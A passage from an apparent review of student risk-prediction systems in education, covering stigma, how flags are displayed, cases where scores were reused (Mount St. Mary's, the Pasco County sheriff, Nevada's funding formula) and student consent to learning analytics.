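Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization*, offer a theory of how such harm arises. They start from the work of the sociologists Link and Phelan, who argue that stigma has four elements. All four must occur together, in a situation where one side has power over the other. In Maya's case they might look like this:

1. *Labelling.* The system reduces four weeks of her life to the words "at risk".
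2. *Stereotyping.* Staff connect the label with weakness or lack of effort, and look for the problem in Maya instead of in the course.
3. *Separation.* The university puts her in a remedial class, or advises her to choose an easier subject.
4. *Loss of status and discrimination.* Staff and other students treat her as less capable, the university monitors her more closely, and she may come to share their low opinion of her.

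Telling staff to keep flags secret might not prevent this. Andalibi and colleagues point out that students who have to attend extra classes or advising sessions will ask themselves why others do not. The theory also helps distinguish between uses of the same flag. If an adviser sees the flag, phones Maya and then forgets about it, Maya has a label but experiences little separation or loss of status. A compulsory remedial course that delays her degree comes much closer to stigma.

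Evidence for the theory in universities is limited. Andalibi and colleagues cite a study by Perez, in which students who had received the "at-risk" label more often felt less capable and had a weaker sense of belonging. But struggling students are likely to get the label more often and to feel worse about their studies even without it. Andalibi and colleagues also cite Lawson and colleagues, who describe emails telling students that they were "more than likely going to fail". Such emails could discourage students, but the fact that they were sent doesn't show how many students they discouraged. Andalibi and colleagues leave measuring the harm to future research.

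*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) objects more generally that dropout prediction continues the old stigma of "the dropout", however accurate the predictions are. Accuracy alone doesn't prevent stigma, but failing a course carries a stigma too, and the failure stays on the student's transcript. If a discreet flag in week four prevents a failure in week fifteen, the student may well end up with less stigma overall. The objection is stronger where flags bring no useful help, because students then bear the label and still fail.

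### Attention for a quiet student

A teacher who sees an amber flag may also give the student more help, although critics fear the opposite. Suppose Maya sits at the back of a lecture with 200 students and never asks a question. Her teacher has no expectations of her until he sees the flag. He then thinks she is more likely to fail, so he looks at her quiz, sees that she has misunderstood one topic, and explains it to her after class.

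In the studies of expectations, students tended to do worse when a teacher expected less of them and acted accordingly. A flag comes with a request to act differently, so these studies do not count against flagging students. In the 37 high schools with a warning system, fewer students failed courses. At the Open University, students whom staff contacted were more likely to stay. In a field experiment on signals of teacher attention, students who received more ambitious personal expectations made larger gains. An adviser could combine a warning with high expectations by telling Maya that her quiz was poor and that she is capable of a good mark in the exam.

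Risk flags are generally both more useful and more dangerous when the teacher knows little else about the student. A teacher who has known a pupil for a year learns little from a risk score and will rarely be misled by it. A lecturer with 200 new students has almost nothing else to go on, so he can learn a lot from a correct flag, but a false alarm can give him a poor first impression of someone who was going to do well.

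Correcting teachers' mistakes is not always good for students. Andrade-Ubidia and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers tend to overestimate their students, and that this helps the students. Even a perfectly calibrated score might therefore do harm by making teachers less optimistic. But optimism can also lead a teacher to overlook a student who needs help, and in that case a less optimistic score is valuable.

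A flag's effect may depend largely on whether staff read it as a request for help or as a final judgement. A 35% risk of failing means that about two in three students like Maya will pass, but the words "at risk" don't convey this. *Using Machine Learning to Identify the Most At-Risk Students in Physics Classes* (2020) makes the same point, reporting that some students with a very low predicted chance of a C or better still got one.

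### What staff could see instead

A university can keep the model and change what appears on the screen. These are the main options:

| What staff see | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score or colour | Shows quickly whom to contact first | Easy to read as a verdict on the student |
| The missed work or poor quiz behind the flag | Staff can check it and know where to start | Leaves out patterns that only the model detects |
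| A flag for advisers but not for those who mark | Cannot influence grades | The teacher may be the best person to help |
| A summary of the whole class | Labels nobody | Cannot point out a quiet student |
| An offer of help to everyone | False alarms exclude nobody | Students who need help most may not come |

Showing teachers the missed work instead of the score seems the most promising option. If they see "Maya has not handed in her second assignment", Maya can explain or put it right, whereas she could only dispute a forecast like "Maya: 35%". The change would also expose flags based mainly on things a teacher can't act on, such as a student's age and postcode, because there would be no missed work to show. Staff might still draw their own conclusions from the missed work, as the German graders did from a weak report, but they would at least be judging something the student had done.

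Hiding flags from markers would address a different problem, and anonymous marking would have much the same effect. A class summary is safer still, but it gives up the main purpose of an early warning system. EDUCAUSE Review describes a university project that gave instructors combined data about all the students in their course instead of information about those at risk. A lecturer could use such a summary to see, for instance, that half the class had never studied statistics, and adjust the first lectures.

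The physics study recommends opening extra tutoring to everyone and using the predictions only to decide whom to encourage to come. This avoids turning away students whom the model missed, and attending doesn't mark a student as "at risk". The encouragement is essential, though, and an email may not be enough. At Nottingham Trent, few students booked a call when invited by email.

Universities can also change what staff do before forming an opinion of a student. In a second experiment by Okonofua and colleagues, some of the 243 teachers read that students' behaviour can improve and that teachers can repair difficult relationships. They also imagined talking to the misbehaving pupil and learning that he worried about whether he belonged at the school. These teachers were about half a standard deviation less inclined to call him a troublemaker than teachers who did other exercises, and they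 felt more able to build a good relationship with him. They also chose somewhat milder punishments for the Black pupil, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. An early warning system could include a similar step, in which the adviser speaks to Maya before writing anything about her in the record.

No one seems to have tested any of these designs against an ordinary risk score. A university with several advisers could do this by randomly choosing which advisers see the score and which see only what work students have missed, then comparing whom they contact, what they say and how the students do.

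## Cases in which risk scores were used for ends other than support

Advisers and teachers who see a flag are supposed to help the student, but other people can use the same information for their own purposes. Reporters and officials have documented in detail three American cases, which involve a university president, a county sheriff and a state government.

### Mount St. Mary's University

In August 2015, first-year students at Mount St. Mary's University, a small Catholic school in Maryland, took a survey during orientation. The university told them that the survey would help them discover more about themselves and that there were no wrong answers. It asked about depression and family finances. It was not anonymous, because it also asked for students' identification numbers, according to The New Republic's *This university compares at-risk students to cuddly bunnies*.

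The evening before, the president, Simon Newman, had emailed the provost. "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th," he wrote, in an email revealed by the student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, in *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*. On 25 September the university had to finalise the enrolment figure used to calculate its retention rate, the share of first-year students who return for a second year. Anyone who left before then would not count as a dropout. Newman expected this to raise retention by "4-5%".

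Suppose 480 students start and 120 leave within a year. Retention is 75%, about the usual rate at the university. If 24 of those 120 leave before the university counts its enrolled students, it can report that 360 of 456 students returned, or 79%, even though the same number left.

The plan could have raised the retention rate even with poor predictions. Suppose half of the 24 students would have stayed if nobody had spoken to them. The university would lose 12 extra students but still report a retention rate of 76%. Any method of choosing students that is more accurate than random selection would raise the rate.

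Greg Murry, who directed the programme through which students took the survey, says he warned Newman that "you might be kicking out some students who would make it", and that Newman accepted "some collateral damage". Newman then told him, "You just have to drown the bunnies…put a Glock to their heads." Another professor confirmed this account.

Newman had asked Murry for a list of students whom their professors thought unlikely to finish the year. The predictions would have come from a survey and a few weeks of classroom impressions, and there is no sign that anyone had tested either against past results. A dean called it unethical to use the survey to pick students for dismissal. The associate provost pointed out that the university could not dismiss students just because it expected them to fail. The president's office extended the deadline by a week, but Murry said "we simply ran out the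 clock," and nobody supplied any names.

No student is known to have left because of the plan. In February 2016, after the story came out, Newman demoted the provost and fired two professors, whom the university later took back. Inside Higher Ed's *Tough Questions for Mount St. Mary’s* reports that the university's accreditor demanded answers about integrity and admissions, among other things. Newman resigned on 29 February (Scott, 2016, *Mount St. Mary’s president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*).

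The trustees had defended Newman until then. In Mount St. Mary's University's *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees*, John Coyne wrote that the programme was meant to find and help struggling students within six weeks, and that staff would talk to a student about leaving, with a refund, only if necessary. He accused a small group of professors and recent graduates of misrepresenting the plan to force Newman out.

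Some of this may be true, and an early refund could be a kindness to a student who is sure to fail. But a programme to help students doesn't need a target for how many should leave, and the only benefit Newman mentions in his email is a better retention rate. The predictions could also have been badly wrong. Grace Wagler, who had phoned her mother in tears every day of her first year, told Scott that she would have left if someone had told her the university wasn't a good fit. She stayed with help from a faculty adviser and reached her third year.

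### Pasco County

The school district in Pasco County, Florida, had an early warning system that tracked every student's grades, attendance and behaviour. The district gave the county sheriff's office access to the system and paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year to station 32 deputies in middle and high schools. In late 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the office was using these records to list children who might "fall into a life of crime".

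The sheriff's office combined the school data with state child welfare records and its own files, which covered runaways, curfew violations and who was friends with whom. Its system rated each child in 16 categories, on a four-level scale from "on track" to "critical". Any one of a single D, three absences in a quarter or having witnessed violence at home was enough for an "at risk" rating. Of the more than 30,000 students in the schools involved, 420 were on the list.

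The office did not tell the children or their parents. The superintendent of schools said he had not known about this use of the data, and neither had the principals of two high schools. He was not worried when a reporter described it to him, because the district's agreement required the sheriff to use the data for "official law enforcement purposes".

The sheriff's office used the same records as many early warning systems, but to predict crime. Failing a course in sixth grade helped the Philadelphia researchers predict who would not graduate, but that doesn't make it a good predictor of crime. The criminologist David Kennedy, whose research the sheriff's manual cites, told the newspaper that the link between childhood trauma and crime is "extremely weak" and that most children identified this way would never get into serious trouble.

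Serious crime is rare enough that most students flagged as future offenders are likely to be flagged wrongly. If 1% of students will go on to commit serious crimes, and a system flags 80% of those students and 20% of the rest, only about 4% of the students it flags will commit such crimes.

The sheriff's office said the list was meant to find children at risk of truancy, self-harm or becoming victims of crime, and that it used the list only to offer mentoring and practical help, such as fishing trips and clothes. The newspaper found none of these purposes in the 82-page manual, which told school deputies to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". One deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen reports on his contacts with at-risk children. The children did not know they were on the list, so its effect on how deputies treated them is hard to determine.

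In April 2021 the US Department of Education opened an investigation into whether the district had broken federal law by sharing the records, according to Associated Press' *Federal investigators to probe Florida school policing plan* (2021). Two weeks later the school board and the sheriff changed their agreement so that deputies in schools lost access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the early warning system, according to Pasco County Schools' *Pasco Schools and Sheriff’s Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing is Approved* (2021). An analyst on the schools' threat assessment team kept access to student information, and in emergencies the sheriff's crime centre could still see records other than grades.

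In the same announcement, Sheriff Chris Nocco said his office had never relied on grades, attendance or discipline to label a child a future criminal, and he blamed the media for misinformation. The manual seems to contradict this, since it lists a D or an F among the factors that make a child more likely to become a criminal.

When the investigation opened, the sheriff's office already faced a federal lawsuit over a different list, one of "prolific offenders" based on criminal histories and social networks. Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on this list. One father, Robert Jones, said they came hundreds of times in a year and arrested his teenage son 16 times. The case ended with a settlement in December 2024. According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the sheriff's office accepted in the settlement that the visits had violated the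 four plaintiffs' constitutional rights and promised never to restart the programme.

The Pasco Sheriff's Office paid $105,000 to settle the lawsuit and called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" in a statement quoted in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether the office's use of school records was legal. A privacy group argues in Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble with Pasco County’s Predictive Policing Program* that this use broke both federal privacy law and the sheriff's contract with the school board.

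### Nevada

Nevada reused a risk score openly, by law, to help students. The state gives school districts extra money for at-risk students, whom it used to identify by whether they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. It now uses a score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds the state's student records. The score runs from 50 to 150, with lower scores meaning higher risk, and estimates how likely a student is to graduate on time, based on about 70 facts such as grades, absences, behaviour and changes in home life.

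Infinite Campus built its risk score as an early warning system, and schools in several other states use it to choose pupils for extra attention, according to Education Week (2024). Nevada uses it to decide how much money districts get. A 2023 state law defines at-risk pupils as the 20% of pupils most in need of help to graduate, and the first cut-off was a score of 72.

These figures, from the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *At-Risk Definition History* (2024), show the change:

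| | School lunches (2021–22) | Risk score (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils counted | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per pupil | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60 million | $199 million |

The number of pupils who qualified fell by three-quarters, while total funding more than tripled. If Nevada had spent the new total under the old definition, funding would have been about $800 per pupil. The state instead chose to concentrate the money on far fewer pupils.

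There was a good argument for a narrower definition. When enough pupils at a school qualified for free lunches, every pupil there counted, and by 2023–24 the lunch programme covered 82% of the state's pupils. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a review for the state, found that 96% of the pupils flagged by the score were also in the lunch programme. Its figures imply that about three in four pupils in the programme were not flagged. Even among pupils who qualified automatically because their families received public assistance, about two-thirds were not flagged.

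Tanner and colleagues consider the score better targeted than measures based on poverty, but this assumes that it predicts graduation accurately, which they did not test. They did find that flagged pupils scored much lower on tests. In English, 60% were at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other pupils. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* argues that the new method is neither transparent nor better targeted.

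Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, says the state's education department set the cutoff for at-risk pupils by starting with the number it wanted to serve and working backwards. The group argues that this let the state say it was "fully funding" at-risk pupils while leaving out thousands who needed help. A cutoff at the 20th percentile does allow this, because a fifth of pupils will fall below it whether the state's schools improve or get worse. The number of pupils labelled at-risk is therefore a poor measure of how many are in trouble.

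A representative of Infinite Campus told Education Week, "We build the tool, we create the number," and said the company was not qualified to recommend where a state should draw the line for funding. Nevada nevertheless drew that line using the company's own risk categories, counting everyone in the "high" and "medium" groups.

A risk score that is useful to a counsellor may be too unstable to base a budget on. Scores can change daily, but Nevada counts its at-risk pupils on a single day, around 1 October. Of the 63,047 pupils counted as at risk in 2022–23, 47% were no longer counted a year later. Some had left the state's public schools, but 27% lost their at-risk status because their scores had changed. Under the measure based on public assistance, only 12% would have lost it for a similar reason.

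The number of pupils classed as at risk hardly changed in Clark County, which has most of Nevada's at-risk pupils, but Washoe County lost 1,833 of its 5,057. At the 2024–25 funding rate of $3,294 per pupil, this drop would cost the Washoe district about $6 million a year.

The new use also means that schools can gain money from low scores. If tutoring raises a pupil's score from 70 to 75, a counsellor can count this as a success, but the district loses $3,294. Schools record many of the facts behind the score, such as absences and misbehaviour, so they could gain by recording more of them. Tanner and colleagues did not examine whether any school had reacted in this way.

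In 2025 a new Nevada law required the state's school funding commission to review the definition of at-risk students. That November, a working group was considering changes to how the risk score was calculated. In December the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) noted that Nevada still relied on the score, while most other states defined risk mainly by family poverty.

### Financial pressure and the sale of risk scores

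Colleges also have financial reasons to predict which students will stay. In *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) studied Centennial College in Ontario, where McConvey worked. They interviewed 33 people in the summer of 2023, including managers, data analysts, professors and four students. Public money had fallen from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' funding in ten years, and the province had frozen fees for Canadian students.

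The college had one type of model to predict graduation and two to predict enrolment. A vice-president said that using data to "maximize our revenue" was critical, and another executive hoped to sell the model that forecast international enrolment. The graduation model sorted students into red, yellow and green for their advisers, and one version scored applicants before they had registered. For applicants, the most informative combination of factors was age, programme and the season in which they applied, but advisers could not explain why this combination mattered.

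Students never learned their risk colour. A director said that nobody seemed to know who owned the data. The analyst who built the model would say only that its accuracy was "more than half".

McConvey and Guha found no plan like Newman's at the college. Advisers used the colours to offer help. But the college already had a score for each applicant, and it had no clear rule about who could decide on a new use for it. They studied only one college and did not test its models, so their warnings about discrimination are about what could happen. (The audit of Ontario student records described earlier provides actual error rates.)

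Companies that sell risk scores appeal to the same financial worries. Vasquez and colleagues collected 132 public documents from 15 such companies in late 2024, including advertisements, blogs and customer stories. Twelve of the companies mentioned "revenue" or return on investment. One company's slogan was "Optimized Student Lifecycles, Healthier Revenues", and another said its product had brought one university $1.2 million in tuition fees. Eight of the 15 used the word "risk", usually for students who might leave. Vasquez and colleagues found that the companies often blamed this risk on what students lacked, such as motivation or good study habits.

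There were exceptions. One company wrote that gaps in results came from colleges' failure to support their students. Another quoted the view that students are at risk only if nobody at the institution is working to help them. Others blamed awkward timetables and confusing rules. These marketing documents show what companies think will persuade a college to buy, but they cannot establish how colleges use the scores.

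A financial motive can benefit students, since a college that loses tuition fees whenever someone drops out has a reason to pay for tutors. The trouble at Mount St. Mary's came from the incentive to raise the retention rate, which a college can do either by keeping more students or by leaving likely dropouts out of the count. Newman was willing to give up the fees of 20 to 25 students to improve that rate.

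### Why scores are easy to reuse

Building a risk score takes years of records and a good deal of work, but reusing one takes almost no effort. The Pasco sheriff needed only access to a system that the schools already maintained. Nevada could take its score from software that already held its pupils' records. At Maya's university, the scholarship office could ask for the advisers' weekly list, which would take a minute to send. Students on the list would be labelled "at risk", with no explanation that the model predicts failure in one statistics course.

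If Maya were refused a scholarship partly because of her 35%, she would probably never find out, so she could not object that she had been ill in the week of the quiz. Staff are then the main safeguard. At Mount St. Mary's, staff could stop the plan because Newman needed them to supply the names. If the university had already had a risk score for every student, he could have sorted the list and picked the bottom 25 himself.

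Nobody knows how often schools and colleges use risk scores for ends other than support. The Maryland plan became public because someone leaked emails, and the Florida list because reporters obtained internal documents. Other institutions may have done similar things without anyone noticing. But reporters rarely write about a counsellor who sees a flag and phones a student, which may be what happens nearly every time. Three cases are too few for even a rough estimate when 62% of American public schools use some kind of screening tool. Researchers could get one by asking a random sample of schools and colleges to report who opened their risk scores in the past year, and why.

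### Rules to prevent reuse

The District School Board of Pasco County's *First Amendment to the School Resource Officer School Safety Programs Funding Agreement* now requires the sheriff to keep a register of every employee who opens education records, with the date, time and reason, and to send it to the school board each quarter. This makes it harder to reuse the records secretly, but it depends on honest entries and on someone at the board reading them. Student Privacy Compass also recommends telling families how and why schools share their data and giving them a simple way to correct mistakes.

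The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (June 2026) proposed that American states set rules for schools that buy AI systems. The rules would require an assessment of the likely effects of high-risk systems and encourage schools to keep monitoring how well the systems work. States would also ban or strictly limit predictive policing tools in schools, and help districts that lack the expertise to question a supplier's claims.

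The limit on predictive policing might have stopped the Pasco list if it also covered systems the sheriff ran outside the schools. Purchasing rules alone would probably not have covered any of the three cases, because Newman's office wrote its own survey, the sheriff got the school data through an existing agreement, and Nevada found a new use for a score in software it already had.

A school could close this gap by writing the purpose of a score into its contracts and data-sharing agreements, and requiring a fresh review for any new use. The purpose would have to be narrow, such as "to help advisers decide whom to offer tutoring". Pasco's agreement already limited the sheriff to "official law enforcement purposes", but that was broad enough to allow a list of predicted future criminals.

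## Consent, notice and the duty to help

The children on the Pasco sheriff's list did not know they were on it, and students at Centennial College never learned their risk colour. Students elsewhere may be similarly unaware of how their data is used. For *Students' Perceptions of Learning Analytics for Mental Health Support*, Freccero, Onwunle and colleagues interviewed 15 students from four London universities in the summer of 2023. The students were confident their universities held data such as their grades, but they were generally unaware of learning analytics, and most were unsure what happened to the data. *Student perspectives on learning analytics* (2025) reports a similar lack of awareness among 18 students at a Scottish university. These students also wanted anonymity, which isn't possible in an early warning system because advisers have to know which students to contact.

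### What students accept

Once the interviewer had explained learning analytics, all 15 London students supported using it to notice when someone was struggling. They suggested automatic messages, or a call from a tutor or the welfare team. Some worried that such contact might seem accusatory or that low engagement would affect their grades. One accepted the idea as long as the data were "not held against me".

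The best recent survey is larger and found less enthusiasm. In *Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics*, Asatryan, Neugebauer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 553 students at a German university of applied sciences in 2022 and 2023. The students rated each of 12 statements twice from 1 to 7, once for "Ideally, I would like that to happen" and once for "In reality, I would expect that to happen".

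Five statements concerned data protection, such as asking for consent before using identifiable data. On average, students rated these 5.9 as a wish and 5.4 as an expectation. The seven statements about learning analytics averaged 5.3 and 4.5. One group, which the researchers call "cautious", wanted data protection almost as much as the most enthusiastic students did (6.2 against 6.3), but was much less keen on analytics (3.7 against 6.0).

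One statement in the survey was that teaching staff would have "an obligation to act (i.e., support me)" if the analytics showed that a student was at risk of failing, was underperforming or could improve. Students expected this less than any other statement on the list. Asatryan and colleagues conclude that students doubt their teachers will support them. But nearly every student could improve, so some may have thought the obligation unrealistic. The students also answered in class, so the survey missed many of those who had stopped attending and were most likely to be flagged.

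Predictions seem less popular than other uses of student data. In *A decade later*, a conference paper from April 2026, 369 participants watched videos of three systems: one described students' learning, one predicted it and one recommended what to do next. They liked the predictive system least. Participants who felt more in control were more accepting, although this correlation doesn't show that giving students control would change their minds.

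*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave American college students a prediction, supposedly from an AI system, of whether they would pass or fail maths. The students questioned its objectivity, especially when it conflicted with their view of themselves. Their doubts were justified, because the researchers had assigned the predictions at random.

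### Who should see the data, and when

Sepp (2025), in *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, asked 187 students at a regional Australian university who should have access to their educational data. An answer of 1 meant "definitely shouldn't", 2 meant "I don't care", 3 meant limited access as needed, and 4 meant "definitely should". These are the averages for some of the groups:

| Who might have access | Average |
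|---|---|
| Instructor | 3.3 |
| Degree coordinator | 3.2 |
| IT staff | 2.9 |
| Staff who mark work | 2.6 |
| Student support staff | 2.6 |
| Marketing staff | 2.0 |
| Government organisations | 1.9 |
| Private companies | 1.3 |

Early warning systems often send flags to advisers and other support staff, but these students were more willing to share data with their instructors. Sharing it with instructors is awkward if they also mark the students' work. Private companies often run the systems, and students trust them least with their data.

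Each student first read one of three notices from an invented university. One was vague, one listed the data the university collected, and one gave the same details as icons, like the privacy labels in an app store. Students then rated how sure they were that the university collected 18 kinds of data, from 1 (sure it didn't) to 5 (sure it did). The averages were 3.3 after the vague notice, 4.1 after the detailed text and 3.9 after the icons. The detailed notices did not make students significantly less accepting of data collection, so fear of putting students off gives a university little reason to be vague. But the study tested notices about collecting data, and students may react differently to a notice that the university will predict who fails.

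In one study of three first-year courses, most students wanted an alert as soon as their work became unsatisfactory. Students' opinions of alerts they have received are harder to measure. *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention* reports that students who answered a survey about the study's emails were generally satisfied, but only 9% of the at-risk students answered.

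Staff tend to welcome predictions too. *Insights of instructors and advisors into an early prediction model* (2022) found that they generally appreciated both the prediction and its timing. They suggested adding more data, including students' backgrounds and learning habits, which a cautious student could easily object to.

Some students worry most that a teacher will see the flag before meeting them. The Hechinger Report covered a panel of students from Macomb Community College in Michigan who feared that a label would replace the impression they hoped to make and would stay with them after they had improved. They also pointed out that one bad semester might reflect a problem outside college. One of them, Adrian Manzano-Anzures, said, "We don't know who is choosing it and who is pulling the strings." The panelists had studied the subject in class, so they were better informed than most students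 and perhaps more critical. Still, research on teachers' expectations partly supports their fear, since expectations matter more when teachers don't yet know a student.

A university could contact the student first. Maya might get a message about her poor quiz and missed assignment, with two days to reply before her teacher sees a flag. The message would need careful wording. New America's *How You Say It Matters* describes a hypothetical student who gets a message about her grades from a sender she doesn't recognise and takes it as proof that she isn't "college material". A message from her own adviser might avoid this. It would also be worth testing whether the two-day delay helps students or just postpones support.

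### Who agrees and who refuses

If universities ask for consent, the students who give it may differ from those who don't. The most detailed evidence comes from *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics* (2021), for which Li, Sun and colleagues emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan. Half were asked whether they would opt in to the use of their data, and half whether they would opt out. The question was hypothetical, and only 272 students (6.8%) clicked on an answer. Of these, 197 agreed to the use of their data and 75 refused.

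Among those who answered, 78% agreed when asked to opt in, compared with 67% when asked about opting out. The researchers report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.39), but their published counts give a p-value of about 0.04, so the wording may have mattered. Confusion may be part of the reason, since at least one student clicked "yes" to opting out, thinking it meant "yes, use my data".

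The groups differed mainly in how often they answered at all. These are shares of everyone who got the email:

| Group | Emailed | Answered | Agreed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,108 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1,104 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 684 | 4.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

If the university used data only from students who had agreed, White students would be about 2.6 times as likely as Black students to be included. If it used data from everyone except students who had refused, more than 97% of each group would remain. In an opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed, one of the Michigan researchers argues that rushing to offer opt-outs may hurt students. The table supports this concern for opt-in systems, but offers little support for it in a real opt-out system, where the university still uses the data of students who don't respond.

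The University of Michigan School of Information's article about the study, *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021), has a misleading headline. Women were more likely than men to answer, and neither gender nor ethnicity significantly affected whether those who answered agreed. The paper also says that Black students trusted the university less, but only ten Black students completed the follow-up survey, and the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). Across all groups, students were more likely to agree if they trusted the university, were comfortable with instructors using their data and worried less about data collection.

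Students missing from the data can bias a model even if they come equally from every ethnic group. Suppose students who went on to fail had been half as likely to agree to share their data as those who passed. The odds of failing in the remaining records would be half the true odds. Maya's predicted risk would drop from 35% to 21%, below the 30% cut-off. If this happened in only one group, a model that scored each group separately would underestimate risk in that group alone. The university would then miss struggling students because others like them had declined. It could detect the problem by comparing the failure rate in its training data with the rate for the whole course, which it can calculate without names.

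### CQUniversity

CQUniversity, a regional Australian university with more than 30,000 students, was already using its early warning system when it started asking whether students had consented. The system, Early Alert Student Indicators (EASI), combined student records with activity on the course site to produce an "Estimate of Success" for each student. Lecturers' online contact was mostly with high achievers, who were the most visible, and EASI's designers wanted lecturers to notice the other students. The university adopted EASI in 2014. By November 2015, staff had used it to send 223,979 emails to 19,915 students, or about 11 each.

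At enrolment, these students had given the university personal details and agreed that it could collect academic data. A pop-up box told them that the information was private, and they had to acknowledge this to continue. The university treated their click as implied consent, although it hadn't explained how or why it would analyse the data. Students who withheld the required information risked losing their enrolment.

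EASI's designers saw no ethical problem at first, because the university already held the data and they wanted to help students. But when they presented EASI, someone in the audience usually raised an ethical question. A later review concluded that the university had assumed it could analyse the data beyond the scope of the original consent. It also found that some academics used EASI in ways its designers had not intended, and that academics labelled students by their estimated chance of success.

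There is clearer evidence of unintended use than of labelling. Most emails offered encouragement or help, but some lecturers used EASI for routine announcements to a whole class. Others wrote discouraging messages, including the one quoted earlier that told a student she was "more than likely going to fail". We can't tell from the emails whether lecturers thought less of students with low estimates. One message classed as demotivating in the review, "If you do not attempt this assessment, you will fail", may have been true and useful to know.

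CQUniversity kept EASI. It offered training to staff and encouraged them to use the word "indicator", so that an estimate would not sound like a judgement of the student. In course evaluations, students said they appreciated the individual contact. They knew that staff could monitor their activity on the course site, but they did not have the same access to their own data. The review left open whether students should be able to opt out.

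### What valid consent would need

A student can meaningfully consent only if she knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse without losing something she needs. CQUniversity's pop-up box met neither condition. The second is difficult for any university to meet, because students depend on the university for their degrees. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) calls the difference in power between students and university staff "immense". For Maya to be free to refuse, her refusal must not affect her place, her marks or her access to ordinary tutoring. She might miss a phone call from an adviser, but that would be part of what she had turned down.

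Nobody can give informed consent at enrolment to a use that the university has not yet thought of. The university would have to ask again, in specific terms, when it planned to build the model. Maya could give a real answer to a question like "May we use your marks and logins to estimate your chance of failing statistics, and show the result to your adviser?" She would learn almost nothing from being asked to agree to "the use of data to improve learning". She should also be able to change her mind, for instance if the scholarship office later asks for the scores.

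Whether students consent can depend on the type of data and on whom they have talked to. *Data sharing in learning analytics* (2025) found that attitudes shifted during group discussions, and that students distinguished between data on how they learn and data on their results. It proposes "interactive consent", in which students discuss a proposed use of their data before deciding whether to allow it. This could produce more considered decisions, but a university would struggle to organise discussions for every new use, and a persuasive speaker could sway a whole group.

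Universities can choose among several arrangements, and the default matters a great deal:

| Arrangement | If the student does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at enrolment | The university treats her as having agreed | She can't easily refuse, and may not know the use |
| Opt-out | The university uses her data | She may never notice that she had a choice |
| Opt-in for each use | The university leaves her data out | Few students answer, and they may be untypical |
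| Notice with a right to contest | The university scores her and tells her | She can correct the score but can't refuse it |

If the Michigan emails had been real requests, 5% of the students asked to opt in would have been included, and 98% of those asked about opting out would have stayed in. Neither figure is a good measure of what students want, since more than nine in ten didn't reply. A question that students had to answer when they next logged in would get far more replies.

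Asking students about every use of their data would respect their choices most, but it could wear them out. Jones, in *Learning analytics and higher education*, proposes a consent mechanism that would give students more control over their personal information. But if students see a new request every week, many will probably "just click accept", as Orion Jacobs, one of the Macomb students, used to do with terms of service.

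Leong (2015), in *When Opting Out of Student Data Collection Isn't the Solution*, would limit opt-outs to uses of data that are "truly secondary" to running the education system. Marketing is clearly secondary. Early warning systems seem to be secondary too, because a university has to record marks to award a degree but doesn't have to predict them. A supporter of these systems could reply that noticing a struggling student is a basic part of teaching.

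Universities could avoid some of the conflict by treating training a model and scoring a student as separate uses. Training mainly requires a complete set of past records, without names, and has little direct effect on the people in them, while a score affects the student herself. After publishing a clear notice, a university could train its model on all past records but let Maya decide whether anyone sees her score. This would avoid most of the bias from missing data and give her control over the part that matters most to her. Students who object to any analysis of their records would still be unhappy.

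A right to contest a flag would be useful under any of these arrangements. Maya can't disprove a forecast, but she can point out that the system missed an assignment she handed in. For this to help, she must learn of the flag in time, see the reasons for it, and reach someone who can remove it.

### Is there a duty to act?

Some writers argue that a university would be wrong to leave its data unused because of concerns about consent. Prinsloo (2019), in *Tracking (un)belonging*, says that universities have a "fiduciary duty of care". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Prinsloo argues that when a student doesn't hand in her first assignment, the university should treat this as an invitation to a conversation rather than assume it knows why. In a distance course with thousands of students, staff can't notice everyone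 who goes quiet, so they may need an algorithm to flag these students.

He had developed this view with Sharon Slade, and one of their 2013 principles was that higher education must use data. According to Cerratto Pargman, McGrath and colleagues (2023) in *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics*, the two distinguish between being "responsible" for data and being "response-able", or able to act on what the data show. A university that had excellent privacy notices but ignored its failing students would be responsible only in the first sense. Someone has to take on the duty to act, but Prinsloo and Slade (2017) admit in *Ethics and Learning Analytics* that it is unclear who will ensure that learning analytics is ethical.

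Kitto, Lupton and colleagues (2016) mention another reason to act: a student who is likely to fail may be wasting a lot of money on fees. They also warn that the prediction could fulfil itself if she believes it and stops trying.

The imbalance of power between Maya and the university supports both sides of this debate. The more she depends on the university, the less freely she can consent to being scored, but the stronger its duty to help her if it sees her getting into trouble.

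The strength of this duty depends partly on what the university knows. A student with an 80% risk of failing has a better claim to a warning than Maya, who will probably pass. It also depends on whether acting helps. In most of the trials described earlier, extra calls, emails or advisers made little or no difference on average. Just as a doctor has no duty to prescribe a drug that doesn't work, a university has no duty to run a calling programme that has failed in good trials.

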